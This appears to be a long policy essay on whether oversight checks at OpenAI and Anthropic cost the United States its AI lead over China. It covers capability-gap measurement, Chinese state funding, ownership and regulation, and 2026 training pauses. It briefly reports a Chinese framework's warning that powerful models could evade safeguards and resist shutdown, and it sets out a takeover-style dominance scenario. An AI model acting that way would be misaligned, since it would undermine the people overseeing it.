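CAISI's method treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is

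p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro answers a question correctly half the time, GPT-5.5 should do so about 93% of the time.

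To convert points into months, CAISI finds the earlier American model that performed at the same level. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, released about eight months before. This method measures how long ago American companies were at the level Chinese companies have reached now, which may differ from how long Chinese companies will need to catch up.

#### Why the choice of test matters

DeepSeek's own results put its model about level with American models released only two months earlier. CAISI estimated a longer lag, partly because it included tests that developers could not have prepared for. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a hard set of abstract puzzles, also not public, they scored 46% and 79%. The scores were much closer on three sets of competition mathematics problems, where DeepSeek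 V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

This is also a reason to be careful with gaps between percentage scores. When two models both get nearly everything right, their scores have to be close, however far apart the models might be on harder questions. Something similar happened in 2024, when the American advantage on a widely used test of language understanding fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the problem to that of college entrance exams, which partly measure how well students have studied for the exam.

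CAISI has an interest in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI, and Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek had an even clearer interest in the result and chose which tests to report.

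#### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Sources disagree on whether the American lead is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart in May showed the lead widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI found the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks had shrunk during 2026. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

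Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because the gap can look smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Four American companies then had models ranked above the best Chinese one, so the national lead did not depend on any one of them.

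The CAISI and UK AISI results in the table predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. The American lead may therefore have grown since July, at least on cyber tasks, though China Daily's figure for October suggests it shrank.

### What the lag of open-weight models leaves out

Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons currently give similar results because the best open-weight models have recently been Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, and Kimi K3 later did better on cyber tasks.

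The estimate that open-weight models are four months behind only approximates China's lag, because the open-weight lag can change without either country gaining on the other. If Meta published a better open-weight model than any now available, the open-weight lag would shrink while China's stayed the same. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if their models were just as good.

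All these measurements also leave out unreleased models. If an American company holds back a finished model for safety reasons but keeps using it internally, the American lead can look shorter than it is. Outsiders generally don't know what each side has in its laboratories, so they usually can't establish that a safety committee has shrunk the lead.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models may overstate the practical gap for cyberattacks. CAISI tested the strongest American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so an ordinary hacker might get more help from a weaker open-weight Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

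### A lead on tests and a lead in use

The Decoder notes that businesses may prefer a cheap model that is good enough to the best one at a premium price. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one.

On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of use at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. The Atlantic Council describes this as a share of global AI use, which is too broad because the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese models also overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, but downloading a model isn't the same as relying on it. ChatGPT, however, had about six times as many daily users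 as DeepSeek, according to a 2025 Fox Business report.

Which country is ahead also depends on the kind of AI. According to Brookings, the United States leads in software and in large models that carry out long tasks, while China leads in physical AI such as robots.

A check on a frontier developer affects the two leads differently. A committee that held back OpenAI's best model would delay the product on which Chinese companies are furthest behind, but it would have much less effect on a business choosing between cheap models. If the fear is that the world will come to depend on Chinese AI, price and openness probably matter more than a few months at the frontier.

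### How imitation keeps the gap small

Arbel and Tokson think "race" is the wrong word partly because the leader's progress helps its competitors advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked and was worth funding. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

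Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is a more direct form of imitation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

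Copying may work less well for the hardest skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest comparison models did on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. American companies block many requests for this kind of help, so there may be few good answers to copy. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from a single set of tests.

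ChinaTalk expects Chinese progress to slow if American companies hold back new models, because Chinese developers would have less to imitate. But spies could still steal a model that its developer keeps secret, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that American companies could stop a determined state.

They also admit that some leads last. China has struggled for decades to match the most advanced chipmaking machines, because the knowledge is held in factories and by experienced engineers, which makes it hard to copy. They argue that AI models are different because the ideas behind them spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. They add that o1 shifted competition towards better algorithms, where Chinese companies could make their own advances instead of following. If so, an American pause would slow Chinese companies less.

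### When a small lead would matter

A six-month lead would matter enormously if the first country to build AGI stayed ahead permanently, but it matters little if the second country loses nothing by getting there six months later. Transformer traces Washington's belief in a permanent lead to the Biden administration, where officials came to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

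Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this belief:

1. AI becomes able to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. Progress speeds up sharply, because it no longer has to wait for human researchers.
3. The country with the better AI now improves faster, so its lead grows.
4. It uses that AI to develop weapons and defences that no other country can match.
5. It uses or threatens force to stop every other AI programme.

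Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Amodei wrote after DeepSeek's success that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Anthropic had told investors years earlier that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That hasn't happened so far. Chinese models are still within months of the best American ones.

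The same lead in months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. As a hypothetical example, suppose that China follows exactly the same path as the United States, eight months behind. If capability doubles every year, American models are about 1.6 times as capable as Chinese ones at any given moment. If automated research makes capability double every month, they are 256 times as capable. The delay is eight months in both cases, but it is far more dangerous for China in the second.

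Even very rapid progress doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. To keep its lead, the leader would have to get further ahead in months as well as in capability, or use its head start to stop the other side. Arbel and Tokson and the believers in dominance largely agree on this. The believers list the use or threat of force among the steps to dominance, while Arbel and Tokson say that anyone who means this by "winning" should tell the public.

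Progress also might not speed up that much. Arbel and Tokson point out that each further improvement in AI has tended to need a much larger increase in resources. Automated researchers would still need chips, factories and electricity, and China may be better placed than the United States to build power stations. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers have also said their models are speeding up their own research, so the effect wouldn't be confined to one country.

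It is also unclear whether better AI would be enough to defeat a country with nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that a country could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that fear of such advances could be dangerous by itself, because a government that expected to lose its deterrent might strike first.

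These doubts don't rule out a lasting advantage, since nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research. But they do affect which delays should worry a supporter of the rivalry argument. Holding back a model that can't yet take over research would give up at most some months of an ordinary lead. Holding back a model that can take over research might give up far more, if its developer also stopped using it internally. By then the number of chips available to run automated researchers could matter as much as the date of the last release, and none of the tests of Chinese models measures the supply of chips.

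## How Chinese AI companies are funded and controlled

Premise 2 of the rivalry argument, that Chinese developers have state backing and no comparable checks, is partly right. The Chinese state supports its AI industry, but much of the money goes to chips and hardware, and DeepSeek has raised most of its money from private investors. Chinese companies also answer to officials who can delay a product, block an investment or punish a company. Those officials have mostly used their powers to protect the Communist Party's political control and keep technology in China, rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

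### Announced money and spent money

The state invests largely through guidance funds, which put public money into favoured industries and try to attract private money alongside it. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts their total size at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), built up over two decades. This figure counts money committed rather than paid in, and covers all industries and some public infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a much wider group than the developers of large models.

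Four national funds matter most for AI.

| Fund | Announced size | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third phase of the "Big Fund" (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Chips and the equipment to make them |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan | Chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, AI and other priorities |
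| Fund of centrally owned state enterprises (2025) | 51 billion yuan | Strategic industries in general |

Adding these figures together would exaggerate the support. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan all came from the Big Fund's third phase, according to zhangxinyue (2025), so a total would count that money twice. The venture capital fund's much larger headline figure, a trillion yuan, is a 20-year target that includes money from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) reports that the manager of the state enterprises' fund planned to contribute about 15 billion of the 51 billion yuan.

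Money from national funds can also come with shorter deadlines by the time it reaches a company. The funds' managers usually pass it to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private investors often run. Wang finds that the national funds can wait 15 or 20 years for a return, but the people choosing the companies often want one within three to five. Local officials change posts about every three to five years and need results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals have a clause that lets investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and about two-thirds of those clauses make the founder personally liable.

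Some of the spending is wasteful. Local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the facilities have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped over 100 projects. Wang argues that the same rush of money also drives down prices and produces companies that can compete abroad, as it did with electric cars.

State investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 per year before 2018, according to PitchBook figures in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). These counts don't measure how much the state paid, since private investors often share the same deals.

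Other kinds of support are harder to add up. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan in financing over five years, but this is also an announcement, not a record of spending. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips. State-owned telecoms companies can bring a developer business customers as well as buy its shares.

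American private investment in AI is far larger than any of China's national funds. The Big Fund's third phase, worth about $47.5 billion and meant to last for years, is less than a fifth of what American private investors spent on AI in 2025 alone. The American government spends only about $3.3 billion a year on AI research, according to the Atlantic Council. It is therefore fair to say that the Chinese state does more for its AI industry than the American government does, but not that Chinese companies have more money.

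### Who owns the leading developers

The four best-known Chinese developers have quite different owners, and none of them is a conventional state-owned enterprise.

| Company | Ownership | Main sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng owns about 67% | Liang and his hedge fund, then Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state-owned companies and others |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders, though a partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors | Its own e-commerce and cloud businesses |
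| Moonshot | Private investors and its founders | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, venture capital firms and state-owned China Mobile |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders since its 2026 Hong Kong listing, and earlier backers | Technology companies, venture capital firms and local governments, then the stock market |

Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Investors valued it at about $50 billion the following month. Around the same time, Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* gave private-market valuations of $954 billion for OpenAI and $1.32 trillion for Anthropic.

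DeepSeek shows why it matters to distinguish state money from state control. In May, Lazarus described the Big Fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, but the state's share looked much smaller when the round closed in June. Of about 51 billion yuan, Liang himself contributed some 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the national AI fund only about 980 million, or less than 2%, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

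The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights, while the other investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. At the reported valuation of about 330 billion yuan, however, the state fund's stake would be only about 0.3%.

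State investors played a larger part in the second round, which closed in the autumn. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites Chinese media reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, 27% of it from state capital. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts. China Mobile and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities were among the biggest investors, but again they have no votes, and Liang controls the company that manages the partnership. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* reports that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%.

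DeepSeek is therefore state-backed, but its shareholders, like Meta's, have no practical way to overrule its founder. Its two rounds raised roughly $23 billion, nearly twice Stanford's figure for all private Chinese AI investment in 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to 2026. Anthropic's share sale raised about three and a half times as much as DeepSeek's two rounds.

### What a company must do before a public launch

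China's main rules on generative AI have been in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company develops without offering them to that public. Before launching a chatbot, a company has to do the following:

1. Check the training data. The company must use lawful sources and filter out banned material.
2. Test the answers. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 1,000 sampled questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Unacceptable answers include those that undermine "core socialist values" or national unity.
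3. Register the service. If it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company submits a security assessment to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and files details of its algorithm. Officials can test the model themselves and ask for changes, so registration works much like a licence.
4. Label the output. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated material with visible labels and with hidden information in the file.

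The tests cover some concerns shared by regulators elsewhere, such as copyright and the protection of children. But Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) conclude in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese officials have viewed model safety mainly as protecting the regime. A safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry, for example, tests how models handle territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies. Chinese chatbots accordingly avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, as Vanguard's *5 things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026) notes.

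China's rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached. Officials had made two of the country's largest technology companies withdraw a feature, but the rules did not stop either company from training a more capable model.

The same is broadly true of the registration system. It can delay an app for Chinese users, but companies have been able to publish open-weight models on international platforms with much less supervision. Domestic review of its chatbot probably does little to slow a Chinese developer that is trying to match OpenAI on a difficult test.

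### How officials overrule managers

Officials can also influence companies in ways that do not depend on a particular product. Chinese company law requires firms to let Communist Party members organise, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three members. A branch in a private company normally has no legal power to dismiss managers, so its influence depends on whether senior managers belong to it and how seriously they take the officials above it.

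A special management share gives the state a more formal role. A state investor buys about 1% of a company or its subsidiary and receives rights well beyond an ordinary shareholder's, such as a board seat. In 2021 a state-controlled investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and appointed one of its three directors. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller, but reports of that deal mention ordinary voting rights, not special ones.

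The state can also restrict travel and fundraising. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would reveal secrets. In April 2026, the government's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its permission. According to Lazarus, Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, prompted the order. Moonshot also had to move its legal home from overseas to mainland China before it could file to sell shares in Hong Kong.

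Chinese officials have also investigated the country's leading AI companies. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September that the internet regulator was investigating the two companies after Anthropic accused them of routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that Alibaba was not the focus, although Anthropic had accused it of a larger campaign. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reported that it was unclear whether the investigation would affect Moonshot's valuation or listing date.

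Regulators were harsher in 2021, when they fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour. They also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company DiDi, removed its apps from Chinese app stores and forced it to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Wang cites this campaign as one reason private investment in Chinese technology dried up. The state then filled much of the gap, providing 82% of new money for venture capital funds in 2024.

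#### Are these powers checks?

Several of the Chinese state's controls over AI companies are governance checks. An official who refuses to register a model or forbids an investment is overruling the company's managers, and a special share that gives the state a board seat resembles Anthropic's Trust in form. A labelling rule is an ordinary law and doesn't count as a governance check.

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee are supposed to put public safety ahead of profits, whereas Chinese officials answer to the Party, which wants AI companies to be obedient and successful. Those officials could use their powers to speed a company up as well as to slow it down, while OpenAI's committee can only slow it down. No Chinese developer is known to have an independent body with the authority to stop a model because it is dangerous.

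A supporter of the rivalry argument can therefore say that Chinese developers lack checks like OpenAI's, but the managers of those developers are not free to do as they like. The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot is a counterexample to the complaint that only American companies must satisfy people who don't share their commercial aims.

### Rules and promises about severe risks

Chinese companies and officials have recently paid more attention to the dangers American safety committees worry about. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu joined American companies in voluntarily promising to publish a framework for severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary domestic safety commitments that covered testing and protection against misuse.

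According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek published a report in the autumn of 2026 naming four severe risks: cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model reaches the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold its parameters unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. The article also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with weakened abilities to attack computer systems.

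These policies are limits that managers set for themselves, like Anthropic's promise to pause. DeepSeek's managers write the analysis and can change the policy, and the company admits that its thresholds are based mainly on expert judgement. Still, DeepSeek would hardly have announced that it might stop giving away its best models, which have made it popular around the world, if nothing were holding it back.

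National guidance has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that the most powerful models could evade their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework guides companies but does not create a body that can veto a release. A month later, China proposed restrictions on exporting some advanced models, according to the Russian article *Китай пригрозил США ответными мерами из-за ограничений против DeepSeek* (2026). Depending on their final form, those restrictions could give officials a say over open-weight releases that the chatbot rules mostly do not cover.

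The public record of compliance is poor. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years, and found published safety tests for only 3.6%, or about 31. Many of the others were presumably small models or minor variants that posed little danger. A count limited to each company's most capable model would be more useful, as would the same count for American companies. Companies can also test models without publishing the results. Still, outsiders have little evidence to judge whether most Chinese developers keep their promises.

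### Toner, Xiao and Ding's 2023 argument

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, gives two of their reasons, which were that Chinese developers were behind their American counterparts and that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology.

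The article was partly a reply to Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American companies and let China get ahead. The newsletter *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* reproduces the article's opening, which describes this warning.

When the article appeared, Toner was a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board had the power to dismiss Altman and did so five months later. She left the board when he returned. The article is about regulation by law and doesn't discuss whether the nonprofit's powers helped China. But its reasoning would also apply to a check inside a company. If Chinese developers are far behind and depend on American advances, a short delay at OpenAI helps them little.

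Later Chinese progress has made much of this out of date. The best Chinese models are now months behind the best American ones, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models that alarmed American investors. Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia chips and on distilling American models, but some American companies now rely on Chinese models too. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, and the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had nearly halved its AI spending by using cheaper models, including Chinese ones.

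Ding (2023) made a related argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. He distinguished between inventing a technology and spreading it through the economy, and testified that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its ability to spread technology. That conclusion also looks less secure now. According to Wang, use of AI models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times as high as in the whole of 2024, after a price war cut the cost of using models by more than 90%. However, heavy use of models does not prove that factories and hospitals have become more productive, which is the harder part of Ding's test.

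The article's conclusion has held up better than its evidence. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the United States had few binding federal rules on AI, so regulation can't be the main reason the American lead shrank. They did so while their own government was reviewing chatbots before launch. A new American rule could still have drawbacks, particularly now that the lead is smaller.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains little by giving up safeguards to extend a lead that disappears quickly. He cites figures in which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But gaps between percentage scores can mislead, and his argument is weaker if a brief lead could become permanent.

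### What holds Chinese developers back most

The leading Chinese developers no longer seem short of investors. DeepSeek first sought about 50 billion yuan in its second round and reportedly raised twice that. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a round that closed in July, after hoping for $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

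Advanced chips are harder to get because the United States restricts their export to China. Moonshot has acknowledged that demand for Kimi K3 strained its computing capacity. Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the Chinese state knows it can't match Nvidia and is putting money into the parts of the industry it can more easily help, including computing infrastructure.

Moonshot can lack computing power while Chinese data centres stand idle because training a frontier model requires large numbers of suitable chips in one place, with fast connections between them. Many local projects probably don't offer that. The state can fund a data centre building more easily than it can get chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell.

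DeepSeek started with an advantage because Liang's hedge fund already had a stock of powerful Nvidia processors. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had developed its V4 model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled in other countries and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched". A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted chips. If the reports are accurate, some Chinese companies have got around the export controls, though buying chips that way is presumably slower and more expensive than ordering them from Nvidia.

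Chinese companies are also trying to do without American chips. DeepSeek said in April that it had used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and it has since worked with Huawei on programming tools for its Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Better tools make Huawei's chips easier to use but do not increase how many its suppliers can make.

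Wang thinks foreign governments should pay more attention to Chinese AI companies' customers. Wang expects that American limits on investment won't stop these companies, because they have enough money, but says they need buyers abroad because competition at home is crowded. The American government has begun to close off part of its own market. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek and products built on it. DeepSeek has only about 4% of the world chatbot market, against 68% for ChatGPT, so it still has many potential customers elsewhere.

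Losing customers would reduce a company's income, but a chip shortage limits both the models it can train and the number of people it can serve. If an American company held back a model for two months, DeepSeek would have two more months to catch up, but only with the chips it could already get.

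## What the checks cost in money and time

No public evidence shows that the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the United States' lead. Both companies have raised enormous sums while a charity or a trust chose most of their directors, and published accounts describe their 2026 pauses as managers' decisions. Premise 3 of the rivalry argument, that the checks cost significant money or cause significant delay, therefore lacks a clear example, though some expense or delay is likely. Premise 4, that no better means would protect the lead, is open to challenge because chip controls and better security could protect it without changing the checks.

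### The money that depended on restructuring

OpenAI's contract with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is the best evidence that OpenAI's old structure deterred investors. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026.

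Quartz's *Water is wet. Grass is green* puts the possible cut in SoftBank's own investment at $10 billion, so the rest of the shortfall would presumably have been co-investors' money. Either way, OpenAI had an incentive to restructure quickly (Fortune, 2025).

SoftBank wanted ordinary shares in place of capped profits. Its published conditions concerned the economic waterfall, the order in which a company's profits go to its backers, not who would appoint OpenAI's directors. OpenAI completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The payment raised its stake to about 11%. The contract is good evidence that keeping the profit cap would have been expensive, but the cap didn't allow anyone to overrule the managers.

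OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May, and SoftBank still paid in full. This weakens one possible reply from supporters of the rivalry argument, that SoftBank signed before the change and may have assumed that nonprofit control would disappear along with the cap.

Altman's firing in November 2023 is better evidence of a cost, because it reportedly made investors wary of nonprofit control. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI had been in the middle of a tender offer, in which staff could sell their stakes, and that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The former employee said many signed the letter supporting Altman because they thought the company would otherwise die. A check that lets a board remove a chief executive overnight is a risk to anyone whose wealth depends on the company, even if the board never uses it again.

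Quartz argues more broadly that OpenAI's old structure was a handicap. It says Google, Meta and Amazon could attract staff with stock options and make huge investments without asking attorneys general for permission, while OpenAI was losing top researchers to companies that offered better equity. Quartz doesn't say how many left. Because it compares OpenAI with American companies, this is the domestic-competition argument. The new shares dealt with much of the complaint.

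Quartz also cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI had made about $1 trillion of AI deals in 2025, including $300 billion with Oracle and $100 billion with Nvidia. OpenAI made these deals before the restructuring closed. Its suppliers may have been counting on the new shares, but they had known since May that the nonprofit intended to stay in control.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic raised anyway

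The largest recent fundraisings all took place with a check in force.

| Company and date | Amount | Valuation | Who chose most directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | The nonprofit |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | The OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion, as the first part of a larger round | $1.25 trillion | The OpenAI Foundation |
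| Anthropic, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | About $2 trillion on its first day of trading | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) also lists $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February, with $50 billion committed by Amazon and $30 billion each by Nvidia and SoftBank. This looks like an early count of the March round, because the February valuation of $730 billion excluded the new money, and adding the March total of $122 billion gives exactly the March valuation of $852 billion. Adding the two rounds together would therefore probably count $110 billion twice.

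OpenAI confirmed the March figures, but The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no company statement on the November round. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in that round, then reduced its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Nairametrics attributes the reduction to worries about how long the industry can keep spending so much on infrastructure. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* adds that investors had lowered their expectations for Anthropic's share sale too. Neither account attributes the reduction to the Foundation.

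These sums show that a company can raise a great deal of money under a check, but not how much it would have raised without one, because nobody can observe the same company with and without the check at the same time. Comparing OpenAI's fundraising before and after October 2025 doesn't help, since the nonprofit controlled the company throughout. The profit cap did change, but investors' enthusiasm for AI was growing at the same time.

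Comparing how much companies raise doesn't show what the checks cost, because the companies differ in other ways. In February 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which has no charity or trust above it, raised $20 billion in a round that included Saudi money. OpenAI, which has a charity above it, raised six times as much a month later, but it had a much larger business. Amazon and Nvidia also had reasons to back OpenAI that other investors lacked, because they sell computing power and chips to AI companies.

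A check could also lower a company's share price without causing any fundraising to fail. In March 2026 investors paid $122 billion for about 14% of OpenAI. Suppose, purely as an example, that they would have valued the company 10% higher before their investment if no charity could replace its directors. OpenAI could have sold the same 14% for about $134 billion. The extra $12 billion, roughly half of what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds together, could buy a lot of computing.

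Alternatively, OpenAI could have raised the same $122 billion by selling about 13%. The existing owners would then have given up one more percentage point of the company because of the charity's control, but spending on AI would not have fallen. The discount could affect the lead over China only by leaving less money for chips, staff or research, and changing how Americans and their foreign investors divide the company doesn't do that.

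### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced several pauses between July and November 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay at the end of November. Some overlapped, so adding their lengths would overstate the total. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

| What the company held back | Dates or length | Who announced or explained it |
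| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, after the Hugging Face attack; partly restored "fairly quickly" | OpenAI, in a company post |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its chief scientist and head of research |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI, in statements and a company post |
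| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | OpenAI, in company posts |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, in company posts |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, and still held back on 18 November | Its head of safety systems |
| Anthropic: training of its next model | Announced on 30 November | Dario Amodei, its chief executive |

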